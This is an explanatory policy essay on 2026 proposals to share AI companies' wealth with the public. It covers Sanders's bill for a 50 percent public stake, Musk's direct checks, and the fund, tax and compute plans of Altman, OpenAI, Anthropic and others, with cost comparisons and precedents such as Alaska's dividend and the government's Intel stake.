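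Britain's next large extension of the vote, in 1867, is harder to classify. It roughly doubled the electorate and followed a demonstration in which crowds broke into Hyde Park, but the Conservatives who passed it also wanted to outdo their Liberal rivals. Competition between elites can benefit people outside them, and might again if technology billionaires or political parties competed to offer larger payments.

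Other reforms involved no serious threat of violence. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after nearly a quarter of the country's adult European women signed a petition. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, although the oil did not depend on most residents' labor. These are exceptions to Hertz's rule, but neither involved a small group of owners giving up its own fortune. New Zealand's male voters already included working men, and Alaska's oil money belonged to the state.

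Alaska's experience also shows how easily a government can reduce a payment, even when the people receiving it can vote. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend to help close a budget gap, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000.

Some Victorian mill owners were more generous than Hertz's comparison implies. In the 1850s Titus Salt began building a village for his workers in Yorkshire, with good houses and later a school and a hospital. But he decided what the village would contain, and he banned pubs. He also needed healthy workers, which gave him a practical reason to look after them that an owner of robots would not have.

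Americans would be in a stronger position than most of the people in these cases because they already have the vote. To deprive them of political power, the owners of AI and robots would have to take the vote away or use their wealth to make it count for less.

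## The June 2026 dispute over checks and public shares

In June 2026, politicians in Washington began to debate whether the public should own part of the country's AI companies. On June 1, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed giving the public a half stake in the largest ones. Four days later President Trump spoke favorably of a much smaller stake, and Vice President JD Vance defended the idea in a podcast interview later that month. Musk preferred checks, and wrote on X on June 20 that it was "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury".

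### What Sanders's bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, so the public should share in the wealth. Thomson Reuters reported that he told the Senate he wanted to tax the companies' stock rather than their profits, calling the stock "far more valuable".

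The bill applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It almost certainly covers SpaceX, which owns xAI. Fortune (2026) named xAI among Sanders's targets, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) listed SpaceX alongside Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft.

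Tesla is a harder case because it had reported no revenue from Optimus as of October. But the bill defines advanced robotics as mechanical systems that use AI to work at least partly without direct human control, for commercial or industrial purposes, and a robotaxi seems to fit that definition. Tesla's sales of large batteries to xAI might bring it under the bill sooner, since the bill counts equipment as part of a data center. If Tesla sold xAI as many batteries in 2026 as in 2025 and the Treasury counted them, those sales alone would exceed the $200 million threshold.

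Each company would pay the tax once, in newly issued shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury, which would then own half of every class of shares, including any with extra votes. In an AI company with SpaceX's share structure, Musk's share of the votes would fall from 82 percent to about 41 percent, and the fund would hold 50 percent.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and only the separated AI company would owe the tax, so the fund would not take half of SpaceX's rockets or satellites. The AI company could not share an officer or director with any company outside AI, so Musk could not run both xAI and the rocket business.

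Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Under the bill, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives they sent to each company's board could pursue those goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

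### How much the fund could pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion at June's share prices. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person a year. Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a month, so even the larger of the two plans for public shares would fall far short of a high income unless AI companies became far more valuable.

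Axios pointed out that the bill does not specify where the cash would come from if the fund kept all its shares. The obvious source is dividends. But the fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, about a seventh of all US corporate profits, for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid dividends worth 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or roughly $200 per person.

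Congress would also have to approve the spending and could fund health care, education or housing instead of checks. Sanders cites Alaska's oil dividend as a model, but that dividend fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill.

### Trump's and Vance's version

Trump was interested in voluntary stakes. On June 5 he told reporters that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). People in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Two percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Divided among all Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $175 each.

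Vance said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that the main danger of the industrial revolution was that "rich people got way richer", rather than mass joblessness, and that this led to fascism and communism in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* quotes him as saying that redistribution makes poor people subservient to rich people. He prefers what he calls "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people "a seat at the bargaining table" before the money is made. According to Digital Today, he also doubted that tax policy alone could spread AI wealth widely enough among workers.

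Vance's worry about dependence resembles Noreena Hertz's. It is a stronger objection to Musk's checks than to Sanders's bill, which would give the public votes as well as money. It also applies to the small stakes the industry had in mind, because a fund with 5 percent of the votes could not outvote a founder with 40 percent. Vance did not explain how his principle would become policy. In The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said he was not surprised that the administration had no plan.

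### Musk's reply

American Bazaar described Musk's post as a response to a discussion of government oversight of AI. Musk does not mention Sanders or Vance in the part it quoted. But the word "better" implies an alternative, and the obvious one that week was public ownership.

Sanders had counted Musk as a supporter of an AI wealth fund. The bill lists him, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among industry leaders who favor one, and quotes his April post calling for federal checks as evidence. Sanders's summary of the bill says that Musk "went further" than the two companies. But Musk's post did not mention a fund, and two days after Sanders introduced the bill, Musk recommended sending money from the Treasury instead.

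Musk's June post does not support a secondhand report that he favors a tax on AI profits to pay for the checks. He did not mention a tax in the quoted words, and American Bazaar noted that his remarks included no funding mechanism. His stated reason also weighs against a tax. He expected that "we will desperately be fighting deflation", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*, and a new tax would take money out of circulation.

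Musk's July remark to The Economist about paying trillions in tax comes closer to a plan for AI's owners to fund the checks, but he did not single out AI profits or tie the tax to the checks. Until he does, there is no good basis for assuming that AI's owners would pay for his proposal.

Musk's argument about deflation gives him a reason unrelated to his shares to prefer checks, since a dividend would not put new money into circulation. But it is not a reason to reject public ownership, because the government could both own shares and issue money.

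### What each policy would cost a large shareholder

Suppose one person owns 40 percent of a company worth $1 trillion. The table compares Sanders's share transfer with a lasting 20 percent tax on the company's profits and with checks that the government funds by creating money.

| | Value of the holding | Share of votes | Value that passes to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No new policy** | $400 billion | 40% | None |
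| **50% share transfer** | $200 billion | 20% | $500 billion |
| **20% tax on profits** | $320 billion | 40% | $200 billion |
| **Money-financed checks** | $400 billion | 40% | None from the company |

The transfer doubles the number of shares without changing the company's value, so the shareholder's stake falls from 40 percent to 20 percent. The tax takes a fifth of all future profits and therefore a fifth of the company's value, while the shareholder loses nothing under the checks.

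These figures depend on several simplifying assumptions. Each share has one vote, and the company's value depends only on the profits its owners expect to keep. The tax is added to existing taxes, investors expect it to last, and the company cannot pass it on to customers. The company invests and earns the same amount under every policy. In practice, investors might expect the fund's representatives to put jobs or safety ahead of profit. If investors expected this to reduce profits by 10 percent, the holding would be worth $180 billion after the transfer, not $200 billion. The checks might raise the holding's value a little if people spent them on the company's products.

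A profits tax would have to reach 50 percent to cost the holder as much money as the transfer, and even then the holder would keep all the votes. Someone who cared mainly about control would therefore much prefer the tax. Even if Musk means what he says about taxes, he might not accept a smaller say in his companies.

Musk recommended the policy that costs a large shareholder the least of the three, as one would expect if the self-interest charge were true. But he had called for checks in April, more than six weeks before Sanders announced his plan, so he did not invent them to defeat it. Many people who own no AI shares also object to public ownership, and some of their reasons are good.

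### The case for public shares

Shares can capture wealth that a tax on profits would miss, such as the value investors see in SpaceX's loss-making AI business. A public shareholder would own part of that value from the start. If AI grew as fast as Musk predicts, the fund would grow too, and Congress would not have to keep raising tax rates.

The other advantage of public shares is that they carry votes. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that Sanders wants the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans. A tax on profits would give the public money from a company that replaced its workers, but no say in whether it replaced them. The fund would also have to publish its votes at least every three months, so the public would learn more than it usually does about what happens in boardrooms.

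Most Americans would probably gain financially as well. People who own no shares would lose nothing, but Axios objected that the transfer would shrink the holdings of retirement savers and public pension funds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), eight companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Someone with $5,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has about $2,000 in those companies. If the transfer took half of that, one $1,000 payment would make up the loss. Someone with $100,000 in the fund would need 20 years of payments. The true losses would be smaller, because the bill takes half of the companies' AI businesses rather than half of the whole companies.

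### Losses and incentives

Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is partly right, since the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if the fund's value halved, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to $500. A crash in AI shares could cut the payment just as it hurt people's retirement savings. Prospect warns that the government might be accepting part of "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions". This is a good reason not to promise people a fixed income from the fund, but a weaker reason to refuse free shares.

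The bill's damage to incentives is a more serious objection, and much of that damage comes from its details. A start-up worth $4 billion would have to give up half its shares as soon as its yearly AI sales passed $200 million. Its founders might well keep sales just below that line or sell the company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the bill would probably reach well beyond the industry's leading firms.

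The bill would also make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half of it already in the fund, sells shares to raise $10 billion for a data center. If the data center is worth exactly what it costs, the existing private shareholders lose about $5 billion to the fund. They break even only if it is worth $20 billion. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow or use their profits instead. Investing profits would avoid this problem because the fund would bear half the cost and receive half the gain.

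Congress could fix much of this by phasing in the transfer for smaller companies and exempting new shares that investors buy at a fair price. The exemption would let the fund's stake shrink gradually below 50 percent, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping investment going.

### Political control and the Intel precedent

Under the bill, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write the lists of possible commissioners, after consulting senior members of both parties about five of the seven seats. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but both leaders were Republicans in June 2026. If the bill had passed then, Trump would have chosen every commissioner from a Republican leader's list, and up to four of the seven, a majority, could have been Republicans.

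Ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. Axios noted that even a small stake would give Washington a financial reason to help AI companies grow. A $7 trillion fund would make that conflict of interest much larger. A safety law that cut the companies' value by 10 percent would cost the fund $700 billion and each American about $100 a year. The commissioners' duty to promote public safety might offset this incentive inside the companies, but it would not bind members of Congress whose voters expected the checks.

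The government's stake in Intel is the best-known recent precedent. In August 2025 the government put $8.9 billion into the struggling chipmaker in return for about 10 percent of its shares. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the government did not need new money from Congress because it used leftover grant money from the CHIPS Act, a law passed under President Biden to support American chipmaking. Intel's share price had more than doubled by late January 2026, which gave the public a large gain on paper.

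That gain is weak evidence for Sanders's plan. The government paid Intel for its shares, whereas AI companies would receive nothing for theirs. The government also took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with its directors on most matters, so the deal did not test what happens when officials use their votes. A president can also put pressure on a company without owning any of it, as Trump did two weeks before the deal when he demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

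US Steel is a better test of public control. The government received a "golden share" with special rights over the company when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy it. *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026) also mentions this precedent. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after the administration reportedly threatened to use those rights. Workers there kept their jobs, at least for a time, and the company kept a plant it had wanted to wind down. Sanders would presumably count this as a success for public ownership, while a critic would object that a politician had overruled managers about which plants to run.

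A public stake without votes would avoid most of these problems, but it would also lose its main advantage over a tax, since a nonvoting stake of 20 percent is worth about as much as a lasting 20 percent tax on profits. The objections to political control therefore explain why someone might reject Sanders's bill, but not why Musk's proposal leaves out a tax, because a tax on AI profits could have funded the checks without putting officials on his companies' boards.

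### Where both ideas stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed the bill. It had no listed cosponsors the day after Sanders introduced it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

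The Congressional Research Service warned in August that companies or their shareholders might also challenge such a law in court. Supporters writing for the LPE Project answer that in 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. But shares, unlike oyster shells, carry votes, and a court might treat taking half of a company differently from taking some of its goods.

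The administration's idea is even less developed. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but none existed by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of July, the White House had released no details of its talks with AI companies, and no plan appears to have followed. According to Fortune (2026), the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares, or would have to place them in some other government-affiliated body. Progressives, looking ahead to the 2028 election, are considering how to use government stakes in private companies for their own goals, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*.

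## How other AI leaders' proposals compare

Several of Musk's rivals in AI also want the public to receive money or assets as machines take over more work. Their plans differ in who would pay, who would own the AI companies afterwards, who would control the payments and how much the plans would cost the people proposing them, though critics such as Noreena Hertz group them together. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made at least four proposals, ranging from an expensive levy on his own company to a plan that could earn it a large profit.

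### The cash study Altman helped fund

Altman put $14 million into a study of cash payments by the nonprofit OpenResearch, according to JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. One purpose was to test whether free money makes people less motivated to work, as Brian Hamilton claims. The study gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

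The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that people who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They were also a few percentage points less likely to have a job. So the payments reduced work, as Hamilton would expect, but by no more than about 5 percent of a 40-hour week.

Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026) reported that many participants said being unemployed made them feel guilty or frustrated. Some went back to school, and one took a temporary pay cut for a job with better prospects. These accounts weigh against Hamilton's picture of people waiting for handouts, though they don't show how many participants would have done the same without the money.

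The study is a limited guide to the effects of Musk's checks. Participants knew the money would stop after three years, so quitting a job was risky. A larger, permanent payment would probably reduce work more. Participants also lived in an economy where employers still wanted to hire people.

### A yearly levy on companies and land

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed the American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give the fund 2.5 percent of their market value every year, in shares. Private landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and the cash to every adult.

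Altman estimated that each adult could receive $13,500 a year within a decade. For 250 million adults that comes to about $3.4 trillion, so the companies and land would have to be worth about $135 trillion. He put their value in 2021 at roughly $80 trillion. He was therefore counting on fast growth, but much less than the tenfold or hundredfold increase Musk has predicted.

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in mid-2026, so under the levy it would owe about $21 billion in shares in the first year. Its original shareholders' stake would shrink by 22 percent after ten years and by half after about 27 years, while Sanders's bill would take half at once. The same levy on Musk's companies would cost him roughly $23 billion a year if his whole fortune, $923 billion in October, were in their shares.

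Altman's proposal is hard to reconcile with the self-interest charge, because the owners would pay and the public would own more of the companies each year. But it would have cost Altman less than these figures suggest. In 2021, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT and was worth far less. Altman also told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, in which case other investors would bear most of the cost. And since every large company and landowner would pay the same rate, AI companies would fund only part of the payments.

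### Paying people in computing power

Altman later suggested what he called "universal basic compute", which would pay people in what his company sells. On the *All-In* podcast, he imagined giving everyone "a slice" of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, sell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

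The proposal's cost to OpenAI would depend on who pays for the computing. Suppose a slice sells for $100 and costs OpenAI $40 to provide. If OpenAI gave it away, it would lose $40, plus the profit on anything the recipient would otherwise have bought. If the government bought it at full price, taxpayers would pay $100 and OpenAI would make a $60 profit. It is unclear from Altman's quoted remarks which he meant.

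The government-funded version of the compute grant fits the self-interest charge better than any other plan here, including Musk's. All of the grant money would go to companies that supply AI, whereas people could spend Musk's checks on whatever they wanted, and only some of that money would reach his companies.

Altman favors giving people a slice of computing power because they would "own like part of the productivity". If computing power stayed scarce, its price might rise as AI replaced workers, so a slice would become more valuable as wages fell. But Altman also wants companies to sell intelligence as a basic utility, like water or electricity, which Fortune (2026) described as "flooding the global market". That would push the price down. Cheap AI is good for people who use it, but not for someone who has to sell a slice to pay the rent, especially if millions of others are selling too.

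The company running the computers would also have a good deal of power over the recipients, because it could change the terms of use or retire the model. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, warns that private safety nets of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency". A government could reduce that risk by letting people choose between suppliers or by giving them cash.

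### From cash to shares

On April 30, 2026, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he now thinks cash alone will not be enough to deal with inequality and the concentration of wealth. He prefers collective ownership, which he said could be "in compute or in equities or something else".

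This was a smaller change than the headlines suggested, since his 2021 plan already gave people shares. It still sets him apart from Musk, who in June preferred checks to public shares.

OpenAI had taken a similar position a few weeks earlier, in a policy paper of April 2026. It proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI acknowledged a risk that the gains would concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as The Decoder reported. It was also open to raising taxes on top earners' capital gains and to taxing automated labor.

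OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) left open where the fund's money would come from. It says policymakers and AI companies should work that out together, in a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If AI companies donated shares to the fund, existing shareholders would bear the cost, but if the fund bought the shares with taxpayers' money, OpenAI would gain a very large new investor. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague. OpenAI's paper calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

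By July, OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $43 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Under the proposal, the other leading American AI developers would also contribute 5 percent, and a fund modeled on Alaska's would hold the shares. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part.

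The public would not receive much. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would provide about $6 per person. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent, the yearly payment would be about $100 per person.

### What OpenAI might get for 5 percent

OpenAI could get something valuable in return for a $43 billion gift. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government that owned shares would have a financial reason to let the company release its most powerful models widely. The White House was still deciding when to allow that when the report appeared. The Decoder adds that a government shareholder would be more likely to rescue OpenAI if its finances deteriorated. The other shareholders would break even if the stake raised the company's total value by 5.3 percent, from $852 billion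 to about $897 billion.

Proposals to share AI's gains may be partly meant to win public support. President Trump, who was considering such a plan, said of sharing AI's success with Americans that "by doing that, they're going to like it better", according to Semafor. Hamilton suspected that Musk's checks had the same purpose. Trump's remark shows that he expected this effect, but it doesn't show that a small dividend would produce it. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" than a way to create a shared benefit.

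OpenAI would also save about $383 billion, at its mid-2026 valuation, if a 5 percent public stake replaced a 50 percent one. Altman asked to meet Sanders in early June and told him that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50 percent. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that the two reached no agreement on Sanders's main points. Semafor reports that Altman first made his offer to the administration in 2025, so he did not invent it to defeat Sanders's bill.

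### Taxes that Anthropic and its chief executive would accept

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been more willing than Musk to name a tax that his own company would pay. In May 2025 he suggested a "token tax" on AI companies to help people who lose their jobs, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025). (Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models process and that developers charge for.) He floated a rate of 3 percent of revenue. If AI companies took in $100 billion a year from their models, the tax would raise $3 billion, or about $11 per adult. Paying everyone a high income would require a far higher rate or a far larger industry.

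Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026, writing in *Policy on AI Exponential* that governments could finance a basic income "through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) described this as a call for governments to tax AI companies. This slightly overstates his position, because he was discussing what might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

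Anthropic's own documents are more cautious. In October 2025 the company published a list of ideas, including taxes on computing and sovereign wealth funds, that it said "merit further study" (Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) was the title). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published the following June sorts its proposals by how bad unemployment becomes:

- **About 5 percent:** investment accounts for all working-age adults, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and tax credits for firms that retrain their workers
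- **About 10 percent:** longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments for people who have used theirs up
- **Above past peaks:** possibly a basic income, public funds that own AI investments, and new taxes

US unemployment peaked at about 25 percent in 1933. Even for unemployment on that scale, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Its list of possible taxes includes levies on AI use, which would fall on Anthropic and its customers, and broad consumption taxes, which would fall mostly on ordinary shoppers. The company says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but has not named a tax or a rate, so what it would pay is unclear. In the two milder scenarios, its framework relies mainly on public money and proposes no new tax on AI companies.

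The framework does give a good reason why new taxes might be needed. The United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so when automation shifts income from workers to owners, the government collects a smaller share of it. In the earlier example, national income rises from 100 to 300 while workers' pay falls from 60 to 30. If the government taxed pay at 30 percent and owners' income at 15 percent, its revenue would rise from 24 to 49.5 but fall from 24 to 16.5 percent of national income. The payment of 60 in that example would exceed the government's entire revenue.

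Anthropic's investment accounts would build on the Trump Accounts for children. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Trump Accounts can hold only index funds, and the company wants them to be able to hold shares in AI companies too. It does not say whether the AI companies would donate the shares. If the accounts had to buy them, Anthropic's investors would gain millions of new buyers for their stock. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

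One part of the framework runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, since it would presumably reduce the company's sales. If unemployment reached about 10 percent and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would support rules that "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms. It wants the rules to apply to everyone, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the same problem in their model of AI layoffs. Hamilton worried that payments would clear the way for faster automation, whereas these rules would slow it down.

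### Khosla and Suleyman

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, thinks AI could automate 80 percent of current jobs by 2030. He told Fortune (2026) that he expects income to shift dramatically from labor to capital, and he has supported a basic income as one response. His main proposal in 2026 was to end federal income tax for most Americans, which would help people who still have wages but not people with no income.

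At a technology conference in October 2025, Khosla also suggested that the government take 10 percent of every public company and hold it in a national pool. An investor like him would lose a tenth of any stake the plan covered, so it requires much more of owners than a basic income with no stated source of funds.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, has used the phrase "universal basic provision". The name implies guaranteed goods or services instead of cash. If prices rose, people would still get a guaranteed doctor's appointment, while Musk's checks would buy less. But somebody else would decide what people need. If the provision included AI services and the government paid for them, Microsoft could be one of the suppliers, which would raise the same problem as Altman's compute grant. Without a list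 of services or a source of funds, nobody can work out what the provision would cost Microsoft.

### The plans side by side

In the table, the costs to OpenAI use its mid-2026 valuation of $852 billion.

| Plan | Who pays | Who owns the AI companies | Who controls the payment | Cost to the proposer or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Musk: federal checks** | Not stated | Present owners | Congress | Very little if the government creates the money |
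| **Altman: American Equity Fund** | Large companies and landowners | Public gains 2.5% a year | Congress | $21 billion in the first year |
| **Altman: basic compute** | Not stated | Present owners | Government or AI companies | A loss if donated, a profit if the government buys |
| **OpenAI: 5% stake** | AI companies' shareholders | Public gets 5% | A public fund | $43 billion, once |
| **Anthropic: accounts and benefits** | Mainly taxpayers at first | Account holders get some shares | Congress and account holders | Not stated |
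| **Amodei: basic income** | AI companies or investors | Present owners | Congress | Depends on the tax rate |
| **Khosla: basic income** | Not stated | Present owners, unless combined with his 10% pool | Congress | Not stated |
| **Suleyman: basic provision** | Not stated | Present owners | Government or suppliers | Not stated |

The American Equity Fund and Amodei's taxes are the clearest evidence that not every AI leader wants the public to pay. Musk's checks fit the charge if the government creates the money for them, and a taxpayer-funded compute grant fits it too. The 5 percent stake is a less clear case, because it would cost OpenAI a lot but might bring political benefits worth more.

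Hertz's criticism applies to these proposals more than Hamilton's does. Amodei's taxes would make owners pay, as Hamilton wants, but would leave the same people in control of the machines. A 5 percent stake would give the public some ownership but little control. Of these plans, only the American Equity Fund would eventually transfer a large part of the companies to new owners. Even then, shares spread among 250 million people would give them little influence unless they voted together.

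Supporting a tax that rivals would also have to pay costs a company less than giving money away on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic could both pay a tax on tokens without either falling behind the other. Their support for such taxes is therefore more believable, but also less of a sacrifice.

### Bills and money

None of these leaders appears to have backed a specific bill that would make AI companies fund payments to the public. Altman declined to support the 50 percent stake in Sanders's bill, and his own 5 percent plan would probably need an act of Congress. The talks were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios, and no transfer of shares appears to have followed.

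Other AI leaders have committed money mostly to research. Anthropic announced $350 million in June, with $200 million for studies of economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship program. Divided among American adults, the total would be about $1.30 each. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own models. Musk has pledged more to the public than either company, promising American children SpaceX shares that were worth nearly $11 billion.

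Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that favors industry-friendly AI policy. The committee spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who wants government stakes in AI companies and a tax on AI use to fund direct payments. It opposed him because he supports AI safety regulation, not because of the payments. But defeating him would still keep out of Congress one of the few candidates with a detailed plan to do what OpenAI's paper recommends.
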